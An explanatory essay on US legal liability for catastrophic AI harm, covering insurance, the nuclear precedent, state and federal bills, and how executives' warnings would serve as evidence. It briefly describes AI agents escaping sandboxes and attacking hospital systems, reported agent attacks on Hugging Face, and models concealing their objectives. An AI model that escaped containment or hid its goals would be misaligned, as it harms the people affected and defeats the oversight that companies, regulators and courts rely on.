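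Weil replies that regulators have to guess the same probabilities before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury at least knows how the system failed. He also argues that jurors don't need to be accurate as long as their errors go equally in both directions. This second argument is unconvincing because companies could not pay every award. A company would keep the whole saving from an award that was too low but pay only what it had towards one that was too high, so errors in both directions would leave companies paying too little on average.

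The economist Robin Hanson proposed giving juries less freedom. They would check a list of warning signs that an AI could kill everyone, and a fixed formula would raise the damages for each sign they found. Weil thinks the formula is arbitrary and that many of the signs, such as a system improving itself, can't be judged with a yes or no.

Strict liability could also drive out smaller developers, who have less money to defend a lawsuit or buy insurance. Trout expects a few large companies to dominate the industry anyway. The more serious danger may be that small developers multiply, because a start-up with few assets has little to lose. In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that the number of small companies in hazardous American industries had grown as liability became stricter, apparently because large companies were shifting dangerous work to smaller ones. An AI company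 might do the same by training its riskiest models in a separate subsidiary.

### Insurance

Compulsory insurance is the usual way to stop companies with few assets from taking risks at other people's expense. Weil would require developers to buy cover before training or releasing a powerful model. The amount would depend on what the model could do, so a small company with a weak model would need little. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model might cause, and the developer could go ahead only if an insurer agreed to cover that harm or investors put up the money.

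This would bring in an insurer, which has a reason to be cautious. Trout points out that the companies that take the lead may be those that most underestimate the danger. An insurer doesn't share their enthusiasm for the product, and it charges more when it is unsure of the risk.

But an insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim. It would charge for that risk only if it had to pay punitive damages after a near miss, and California and New York do not allow insurers to cover punitive damages. The two parts of Weil's proposal would work together there only if legislators changed that rule.

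Insurers have been trying to reduce their exposure to AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced exclusions that let insurers remove cover for harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some of its other policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI. Other insurers sell cover for AI mistakes, including through Lloyd's of London, but mainly for ordinary business losses, such as those caused by a chatbot giving a customer wrong information.

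Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported. Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that insurance did not fully cover a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised to cover some of its business partners' losses without limit.

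Weil takes the warning as support for the claim that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe. An opponent could cite it as evidence that a strict insurance requirement could amount to a ban. Weil would accept a ban on a model too dangerous to insure, but an insurer might also refuse to cover a safe model just because it could not measure the risk.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst possible accident and companies would not build reactors without insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the Act, victims of a serious accident do not have to prove that anybody was careless. The reactor's operator pays even if a supplier caused the accident, and the law limits the total payout.

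The money now comes in layers:

- The operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
- If that runs out, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With more than 90 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion.
- If the damage exceeds $16 billion, Congress decides what further help to provide.

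In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposes making frontier AI developers strictly liable for accidents that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. They alone would have to pay, and they would need insurance up to a limit. Making one company solely liable avoids lawsuits over who was to blame and stops several companies from insuring the same risk. Nuclear law makes the company that runs the reactor liable, rather than the one that designed it. Trout instead chooses the developer because it understands the model best. If a university carelessly retrained a model and a disaster followed, the developer would pay for the university's mistake.

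Trout also expects insurers to improve safety. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and the industry set up its own inspection body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That body once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that the utility's two top executives had ignored, which led to the executives' dismissal. Operators have a reason to support such inspections because each would help pay for another operator's accident.

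Sharing the cost would be harder in AI because there are so few frontier developers. If five of them had to raise $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion. Trout mentions a limit of around $200 billion, which would come to $40 billion each.

Trout and Weil disagree mainly about the limit itself. Trout argues that every company's liability is already limited to what it can pay. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay more than that, so victims would be better off with a limit of $200 billion and insurance to match. Trout also thinks that without a limit, insurers would charge unaffordable premiums, and that raising the limit far above $200 billion would lead companies to build less AI without making what they do build much safer.

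Japan's experience supports part of this argument. Japanese law puts no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, but when the Fukushima plant melted down in 2011, its owner could not pay and the government had to rescue it. The disaster eventually cost around $200 billion by official estimates, more than ten times what the American system could raise.

Weil objects that a limit makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. He wants liability to prevent catastrophes, and a developer that never has to pay more than $200 billion has no financial reason to avoid a disaster ten times worse. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so nuclear safety does not depend on what the operator might have to pay. Nobody could yet write equivalent rules for highly capable AI.

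For harm beyond the limit, Trout suggests that the government charge developers in advance. Nuclear operators once paid the government a fee for extra protection, but the fee depended only on a plant's power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce it. Trout would base the AI fee on risk, as estimated in a regular survey of experts and developers. Respondents would also predict how others would answer, and would earn the most for answers that proved more common than predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest too. Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

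Charging developers in advance avoids waiting for a near miss. The fee for training a single model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would be $80 billion, not $8 trillion. The fee would still be more than half of what Anthropic had on hand. The government would collect the money while there was still time to spend it on safety research, as Trout wants.

Either plan would need legislation. The clearest attempt so far was a Rhode Island senate bill introduced in 2025. It would have made developers of powerful models strictly liable for certain injuries to people not using the model, if a human who acted as the model did would have committed a tort. A committee held the bill for further study, and it did not become law that year.

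## The view that liability should be limited and safety left to regulators

While Rhode Island's senators considered strict liability, legislators elsewhere were proposing to protect developers from lawsuits. Some supporters of this protection want expert regulators to set safety rules in advance, instead of leaving juries to decide afterwards what a company should have done. Others want fewer rules as well as fewer lawsuits, because they think rules and lawsuits would both hold back a useful technology.

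### Regulators instead of juries

In 1984 Steven Shavell argued that safety rules work better than the threat of a lawsuit when a company couldn't pay the full damages or would probably escape being sued. Both conditions fit an AI catastrophe. But Shavell also thought that liability works better when companies understand the risks better than officials do, which is also true of AI. His argument therefore supports regulating against the worst disasters more than it supports ending lawsuits over smaller ones.

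Jurors rarely have technical training. To decide whether OpenAI should have built a better sandbox, they would have to choose between experts hired by each side. A regulator can employ its own engineers, inspect a company before anything goes wrong and apply one rule to every company. Juries in different states may also disagree about the same conduct, so a company with users in those states cannot be sure what the law requires.

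Jurors also hear from the people a product has injured but not from the people it has helped. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in a 2008 case about a balloon catheter that had burst in a patient's artery, writing that "the patients who reaped those benefits are not represented in court". The Supreme Court's ruling barred most state-law claims over the safety of medical devices that federal officials had individually approved. If an AI model helped discover a hundred drugs and also caused a fatal accident, a jury would hear mostly about the accident.

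Vaccines show how lawsuits can drive a useful product off the market. In the 1980s, two of the three American companies making a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough stopped making it because of lawsuits. The third estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales. In 1986 Congress restricted such lawsuits and created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured people without requiring them to prove carelessness.

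In both cases the public got something in return for giving up lawsuits. Officials had reviewed the catheter before it went on sale, and people injured by vaccines had another source of compensation. AI developers offer neither protection. No American agency has to approve a frontier model, and ArcaMax reports that the federal reviews President Trump ordered shortly before June 2026 are voluntary.

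The most detailed plan for a real regulator is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July 2026. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent organisation to assess their precautions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Defying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, which addresses Scalia's complaint about juries.

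The FRONTIER Act would not shield developers from lawsuits, however. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) lets states keep enforcing general laws, such as negligence law, that do not target AI developers. It gives immunity only to the assessors. If an assessor carelessly passed a dangerous model, it could lose its licence, but victims could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

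One weakness of the bill is that it defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Trahan's office describes a power to raise that threshold but not one to lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the regulator might have to ask Congress for a new law.

### Fewer rules and fewer lawsuits

The second group distrusts regulators too. Londono (2026) wrote *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, after the November 2026 midterm elections. He said that members of the new Congress wanted "heavy-handed" regulation. Because Trump could veto such regulation, Londono saw an opportunity for lighter rules that dealt with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation.

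People who take this view worry that large damages and complicated rules favour the biggest companies, which can afford the lawyers. The threat may be greatest for developers that release open-weight models. They earn nothing from most downloads but could be sued over misuse, so the safest choice is not to release a model. Supporters of limited liability also worry about foreign competition, because an American court can bankrupt an American developer, but a Chinese company whose model Americans download may have no assets in the United States to seize.

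These arguments are better reasons to protect small developers and open models than to protect OpenAI or Google. A foreign company that sells to American customers has revenue that an American court might reach. And limiting liability shifts the cost of an accident to the victims, unless the government compensates them.

### How a safe harbour works

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. The company knows in advance what it has to do, and the public gets whatever safety the conditions provide. If the conditions are weak, the public is worse off, because injured people lose their right to sue and the company has to do little in return.

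The narrowest of the recent proposals is the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Senate in June 2025. Suppose that a radiologist uses an AI system that misses a tumour. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient could sue the radiologist but not the developer. The developer would have to:

- publish a description of the system's training data, test results and limitations;
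- publish the instructions that shape its behaviour, apart from trade secrets unrelated to safety;
- warn professionals about its known failures;
- update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new fault.

The bill would not protect a reckless developer. Lummis said it "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", according to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). She wanted doctors, lawyers and other professionals to remain responsible for checking what an AI system tells them. That makes sense as long as they can check it. If the system becomes much better than a radiologist at finding tumours, the radiologist may have no good way to catch its mistakes.

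The findings of the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 mention that industry leaders have discussed superintelligence that could reshape American society. But the bill's protection concerns AI that helps professionals advise clients, which has little to do with catastrophes such as an agent escaping from a laboratory. The American Institute of Physics' web page on the bill lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction.

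California's SB 813 started out much broader, with a March 2025 version that gave developers immunity from civil suits over harm caused by a model that a private body had certified (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The attorney general would choose the certifying bodies. Developers could decide whether to take part, and a certifier could withdraw its approval, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. In *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, the Reason Foundation cautioned legislators against deciding too early what the rules should be and who should judge whether a company was making an honest effort. Another danger is that developers would look for the most lenient certifier.

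By May 2025 McNerney had replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This gave certified developers much less protection, because plaintiffs in negligence cases have to prove carelessness anyway.

The bill the governor signed on 9 September 2026 no longer contained even the presumption. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a system for approving expert AI auditors, but no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so a developer can show the jury a good audit and still lose. BSA, a software industry group, had objected in August that California's standards might diverge from international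 ones.

Illinois considered limiting developers' liability for the largest AI disasters. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) covered cases in which a frontier model played an important part in killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion of property damage. The model had to have either helped someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction or done something on its own that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a report on its tests would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

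The bill did not set a minimum standard for the protocol. A developer had to summarise how it tested for danger, what results would worry it and what it "may" then do, but it could choose weak tests and follow them faithfully. It could also qualify by accepting European Union safety requirements or letting a federal agency test its models, but these routes, which would have brought in outside judgement, were optional.

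Critics object that safe harbours protect a company even when the precautions it promised don't work. Suppose a developer says its filters will stop a model from helping terrorists. It tests them as promised but misses a serious gap that a careful engineer would have noticed. A terrorist uses the gap and kills 200 people. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could win by showing that the developer should have found the gap first, but under SB 3444 they would have to prove that the developer consciously ignored the risk.

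Oddly, the threshold also meant that a careless developer could be liable for an attack that killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but not for one that killed 100. Supporters might reply that only the largest claims threaten a company's survival, so only those need a limit. That is also the usual defence of the cap on nuclear operators' liability, but nuclear operators have to buy insurance and contribute to a common fund, whereas SB 3444 provided no compensation for victims.

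The bill would also have done little for start-ups, because it applied only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing. In May 2026 it went back to the Illinois Senate's Assignments Committee, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker instead signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which resembles laws in New York and California.

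### Attempts to override state laws

Many opponents of state AI laws would rather have Congress override them all than fight each one. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were circulating a new proposal, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025).

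On 11 December 2025, Trump directed White House officials by executive order to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the plan still depended on Congress.

Obernolte and Trahan published a 269-page draft in June 2026 that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the draft exempted state laws of "general applicability", a category that would normally include negligence law. After seven weeks of comments, they turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which would block only state rules about disclosing catastrophic risks, auditing and reporting incidents. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, Capitol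 Releases reported.

In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus in Congress and that Trump still opposed regulation. Democrats then won the midterms and will control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects states to keep making their own rules but thinks a federal standard is possible. It would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. For now, the state laws remain in force, and people can still sue developers in state courts.

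### Bills that would extend liability

Some members of Congress want to make developers easier to sue. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development Act*, or AI LEAD Act. Hawley pointed out that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" (Senate Judiciary Committee announcement).

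The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product by treating all AI systems as products. People could sue in federal court over careless design, inadequate warnings or broken promises. They could also sue over an unreasonably dangerous defect, even if the developer had taken "all possible care". The bill covers financial loss and emotional distress, which negligence law often leaves uncompensated. Like Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, it would sometimes let a jury infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened.

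The bill is close to the opposite of a safe harbour, because breaking a safety rule would make a product defective, but obeying the rule would not prevent a jury from finding a defect. States could keep stronger protections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, so companies would not get a single national rule. The bill partly addresses the worry about foreign rivals by requiring foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, and by banning their systems if they refuse. Such a ban would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download.

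The bill might not cover harm from unreleased agents like those that attacked Hugging Face because, like existing product law, it focuses on what a developer has sold or distributed. It would apply to harm that happened before it became law, which the law firm Barnes & Thornburg thinks could be unfair to companies. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists the bill as introduced but not passed.

Applying each proposal to the same accident shows how they differ. Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that attacks hospital computers on its own and causes 200 deaths. The developer followed its published safety protocol but carelessly missed a serious flaw.

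| Rule | Could the families win by proving carelessness? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence law | Yes |
| RISE Act | Yes, because no professional was using the agent for a client |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | No, if a private body had certified the model |
| SB 813, May 2025 version | Yes, if they overcame the presumption of reasonable care |
| SB 813 as signed | Yes, but the developer could use an audit as evidence |
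| Illinois SB 3444 | No, they would have to prove recklessness or intent |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, under ordinary state law |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, and they could also win by proving a dangerous defect |

### Warning of catastrophe while seeking limits

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444. Altman had signed the statement on extinction three years earlier, so his company was supporting protection from liability for some of the disasters its leaders had warned about. Anthropic, whose leaders have given similar warnings, opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" and said that transparency laws should also hold developers accountable. He exaggerated, since the bill made exceptions for recklessness and intent and its protection did not cover smaller accidents. Anthropic could also oppose the bill without accepting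 strict liability.

OpenAI's position is not necessarily hypocritical. A company that thought its models could never kill 100 people would have little use for such a liability shield. The companies that built the first nuclear reactors also asked for limits on their liability because they took the danger seriously. OpenAI has said in its dispute with Florida that it wants rules for the whole industry. SB 3444 fits that position because it would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

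The stronger criticism is that OpenAI supported SB 3444 even though it required so little of developers in return for limited liability. A developer could have qualified by publishing its own safety protocol and test results. Five months after the company backed the bill, Altman warned publicly about humans losing control of AI. If such a loss of control had led to a disaster covered by the bill, the victims would have had to prove that OpenAI was reckless, and their first evidence would probably have been Altman's warning.

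## What a statement of danger proves in court

A jury would hear Altman's warning only if a judge admitted it as evidence. Plaintiffs can nearly always use a defendant's own words, even though courts usually exclude hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true. Courts exclude hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker, and that reason does not apply when the speaker is the defendant, who has no need to cross-examine itself.

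In federal courts, the *Federal Rules of Evidence* extend this to statements that the opposing party adopted or authorised, and to what employees say about their work while still employed. The speaker does not have to confess to anything. Lawyers used to call such statements "admissions", but the committee that drafts the rules dropped the word in 2011 because it was confusing, according to *§ 32.05 Statements ("Admissions") of Party-Opponents*.

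Most of the warnings that plaintiffs quote would pass this test. Amodei was running Anthropic when he gave his 25% estimate, and the chief executives who signed the 2023 statement on extinction adopted it. Hubinger's post about Anthropic's lack of a plan for superintelligence probably qualifies too, because aligning AI is his job there. California's state courts, where the nonprofits are suing, are stricter because they require the speaker to have had authority to speak for the company. That usually means someone senior, so a research leader's post on X might not count.

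Altman's 2015 remarks are harder to use against OpenAI, which did not exist when he made them. But Florida has sued Altman personally, and the remarks are his own. They are also not hearsay if Florida's lawyers offer them only to show what he had in mind when he helped found the company, and not to prove that AI is dangerous. If evidence counts against one defendant but not another, the federal rules published by the U.S. Courts require the judge to tell jurors so when a party asks. Amodei's estimate would therefore not be evidence of what Google knew.

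People who have left a company no longer speak for it. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable purpose, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded a former OpenAI executive's social media posts about why he had quit (*Pretrial Order No. 2*, March 2026). Coxon resigned from Anthropic before warning the public, so a plaintiff might have to call Coxon as a witness.

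### Speculation and prejudice

A judge can still exclude a statement that is not hearsay. Evidence has to be relevant, but that only requires it to make a fact that matters to the case slightly more or less likely. A prediction that everyone will die is an obvious candidate for exclusion even if it is relevant, because a judge can exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof.

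In his case against OpenAI, Musk wanted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, to tell the jury about the risks of AI. OpenAI's lawyers called Russell a "prominent AI doomer" and dismissed his views as "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group, pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signed the same statement on the risk of extinction from AI as Russell.

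At a hearing that month, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell put the risk to humanity at 1% to 3% a year for ten years, which would total about 10% to 26%. According to Local News Matters, the lawyer argued that the figures had no scientific basis and might make jurors afraid for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers replied that Russell was only citing industry leaders' estimates to support his view that the risk existed.

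Gonzalez Rogers let Russell testify that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue AGI anyway. She did not let him say that the risks could become catastrophic. Musk's side had confirmed that the probabilities of catastrophe were not Russell's own, and an expert may not simply pass on other people's claims. She also thought that unsupported figures would prejudice the jury more than inform it.

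A plaintiff suing Anthropic could quote Amodei directly. That would deal with the hearsay problem but not the risk of prejudice. If the plaintiff used the quote to prove that AI really has a 25% chance of going very badly, a judge would ask how Amodei arrived at the number. The statement itself would be enough to prove only that he was worried, and the judge could tell jurors not to use the figure for any other purpose.

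The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Gonzalez Rogers had made clear early in the trial that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers. When the subject came up anyway, she told Musk's lawyer to keep to the issue, according to TechRadar. eWeek observed that Russell's testimony about danger in general did not answer the central legal question (*Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, 2026). The jury then found that Musk had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so nobody learned how much weight the jurors gave Russell's testimony.

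The nonprofits may have less trouble with unfair prejudice. A judge will decide whether to grant their injunction, and judges worry less that alarming evidence will sway them than that it will sway jurors.

### Four statements and one accident

Suppose again that an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers, and that a patient dies. The family's lawyers find four statements made before the accident. The table shows roughly how much each would help their case.

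| Statement | Was this kind of harm foreseeable? | Did the company know of the danger? | Was it careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive says AI has a 25% chance of ending very badly | Slight help | Slight help | No help |
| A published report finds that this model can get around network controls | Strong | Strong | Some help, if the company then changed nothing |
| An engineer tells a manager that the sandbox has a hole in it | Strong | Very strong | Strong, if the company could have fixed it |
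| A share prospectus lists models escaping control as a risk | Some help | Some help | No help |

None of the statements proves causation. The family needs to prove it with the computer logs, which would show how the agent got in and whether better containment would have stopped it.

The chief executive's forecast is the least useful of the statements, although it is the easiest to quote. It does not mention hospitals, hacking or this model, or indicate what the company should have done differently. A lawyer might use it to show that the company took the possibility of losing control seriously, but would need other evidence to connect the forecast to the death.

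The published report is much better evidence, because the company measured the danger itself and cannot easily call it speculation. OpenAI's June 2026 finding that one of its models could help novices create biological threats is an example. But careful companies also test their models, so the report helps the defence unless the family can show that the company ignored the result. The report also does not prove that the model was defective, because a dangerous capability can be useful too, as when people use a model to find security flaws and fix them.

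The engineer's message is the most damaging because it identifies a precaution and shows that someone at the company thought it was necessary. The company could reply that engineers send thousands of worried messages, most of them about problems that never hurt anyone. To win punitive damages in California, the family would also have to prove that an officer, director or managing agent shared the blame, so a message that never got past a junior manager might not be enough. The chief executive's forecast shows that somebody senior was worried, but not about the hole in the sandbox. The family's best evidence would be a reply from the chief executive to the engineer, because it would show that somebody senior knew about the engineer's warning.

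The prospectus is a statement by the company as a whole, and the company's lawyers will have checked every word. But companies list almost everything that might go wrong because investors can sue them over omissions, so the list is weak evidence of how likely the company thought each risk was. Anthropic's warning about its own models concealing their objectives would help the family more than its sentence about existential risks from AI in general.

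Investors can also sue a company for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed such a suit against Google's parent company over a security flaw. An AI company could face a similar claim if it told investors that its models "could" escape when one already had.

### The same words in the company's defence

Axios predicted in October 2026 that lawyers for the AI companies will argue that their clients warned people about the dangers and took pains to reduce them. But the lawyers cannot simply play interviews with the companies' executives to the jury as proof. According to Indiana University's notes on the subject, a party cannot use the rule on an opponent's statements to offer its own.

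Developers can usually put a quotation back into context. If a plaintiff introduces part of a statement, the developer can insist on any other part that the jury ought in fairness to hear at the same time. Jurors who hear Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going very badly would also hear his 75% chance of things going very well.

A warning can defeat a product liability claim that the company failed to warn, but only if it gives people something they can act on, such as "do not let this agent use your bank account without supervision". Telling the world that AI might destroy humanity does not help a hospital patient who has never used the product. In American courts, a warning also generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design that the manufacturer could reasonably have improved.

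The warnings may be more useful as evidence of the company's attitude. A company that studied the danger, published its findings and asked for regulation will look less callous than one that said nothing, which matters for punitive damages. Attitude matters less for negligence, because a company can worry about a danger and still be careless, like a driver who tells his passengers that the brakes feel soft and then drives on.

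Companies will also say that the estimates were only opinions. A plaintiff can use a defendant's opinions as evidence, as well as its factual claims, but the company can argue that jurors should give these opinions little weight because an executive guessing at the future of a whole technology has no special knowledge of it.

Some of the warnings were requests for government action. The US Constitution protects the right to ask for new laws, so Musk could not be liable merely for telling senators that AI was dangerous. A plaintiff might still use what he said to show what he knew. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed judges to admit evidence of lobbying when it sheds light on other conduct and is not unduly prejudicial. Judges may hesitate to admit such evidence if doing so would discourage companies from asking for safety rules.

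### Tobacco and the accusation of concealment

People who want to sue AI companies often think of tobacco. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. According to Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026), published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, they decided to call for more research. In 1963, the top lawyer at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson wrote privately that nicotine was addictive. In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress they believed nicotine was not addictive.

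The tobacco companies' private papers mattered because they contradicted what the companies had said in public. In 2006 a federal judge found that the major companies had deceived Americans for decades. AI executives, by contrast, have said in public that their industry might kill everyone, so a plaintiff can't use those warnings to prove that the industry kept the risk of extinction secret.

Florida's case against OpenAI has this problem. The complaint by the Florida Department of Legal Affairs, which Uthmeier heads, accuses the company both of racing ahead "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT" and of deceptive trade practices. OpenAI can answer that nobody was deceived, because Altman gave his warnings on television and in magazines. Florida makes that answer more persuasive if it emphasises how public the warnings were.

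Florida can avoid the contradiction by separating Altman's warnings from what OpenAI told parents about its chatbot. Altman warned about future AI that might escape human control. If OpenAI meanwhile reassured parents about a chatbot that it knew could harm their children, his warnings did not correct that false impression. American law also allows a plaintiff to make alternative claims, so Florida does not have to choose between its claims at the start.

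California's case is closer to the tobacco cases, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public about only some of the times it had lost control of agents. If he can prove that the company misled people about this, he will not need Altman's warnings of existential danger.

The later tobacco cases show how far a public warning can protect a company. American cigarette packets have carried health warnings since 1966, and manufacturers argued that smokers knew the risk. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the federal law on those warnings blocked many claims that the companies should have warned people better, but not claims that they had lied. No such federal law protects AI companies, but the difference between failing to warn people and lying to them would probably still matter to a jury.

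### Whether the warnings are marketing

Kayser-Bril thinks AI executives talk about extinction to distract politicians from discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that AI already causes. He points out that Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them stopped. By September the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI law.

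This shows that the warnings may have been useful to the companies, but not that the executives disbelieved them. A company might call for everyone to stop and still keep going because it fears its rivals. Kayser-Bril himself notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of a catastrophe, which suggests that frightening people is not an obvious way to sell a dangerous technology.

If Altman's warnings were insincere, a plaintiff could still use them to show that the harm was foreseeable, because foreseeability does not depend on what he privately believed. Recklessness and punitive damages would be harder to establish, since they usually do depend on it.

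But a company that told a jury its chief executive had been exaggerating would be admitting that it misled the public, and perhaps investors too. It is more likely to attack the estimates as speculation when someone else repeats them, as OpenAI did in Musk's case. Private messages would be better evidence of what executives believe. Coxon says executives sound calmer in the press than in private, the opposite of what one would expect if their warnings were marketing.

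### The incentive to stay silent

If honest warnings help plaintiffs, a company's lawyers have a reason to discourage them. Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen wrote in an October 2026 Axios analysis that "candor is good for safety but terrible for litigation." They said no industry had ever documented its own foreseeable risks so loudly, and they expected companies' lawyers to push hard for executives to say less.

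Saying less in public would protect a company less than it might seem. Independent scientists have published plenty of warnings about AI, so a jury could find that a catastrophe was foreseeable even if every executive had kept quiet. Companies have the most legal reason to suppress internal statements, because these show knowledge of a particular fault. Suppressing them would also do the most harm. Interviews about extinction rarely make a model safer, but a company is less likely to fix a leaking sandbox if its engineers are afraid to write down that it leaks.

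AI companies softened their tone in the first half of 2026, though apparently for reasons other than legal liability. In April, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric after personal attacks on some of them (Angelo, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better…’*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also called for people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" after a week of violence. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that he and his fellow chief executives had spent a decade talking about AI in existential terms.

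By June several executives were retreating from their predictions about jobs. Altman said he and his team had been "pretty wrong" about AI's effect on white-collar work, according to Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said he had meant that AI would automate tasks, not whole professions. Il Post's *Ora le aziende di AI vogliono rassicurarci che andrà tutto bene* (2026) attributed the change to the industry's terrible reputation and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares, and did not mention liability.

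Others kept issuing warnings. In May Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference at the Vatican that AI might well displace human labour "at very large scale". Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasted him with the more cheerful Altman. In September, three months after Florida quoted Altman's old remarks in a lawsuit, the warnings about losing control of AI became starker than ever. So there is little public evidence so far that fear of liability has silenced anyone, though it could be affecting what people write inside the companies, where outsiders would not see it.

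### The lawsuit over an agreement to slow down

One lawsuit attacks safety statements directly. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI company in a federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to slow AI development and so broke antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they argue that subscriptions will be worth less if the products improve more slowly.

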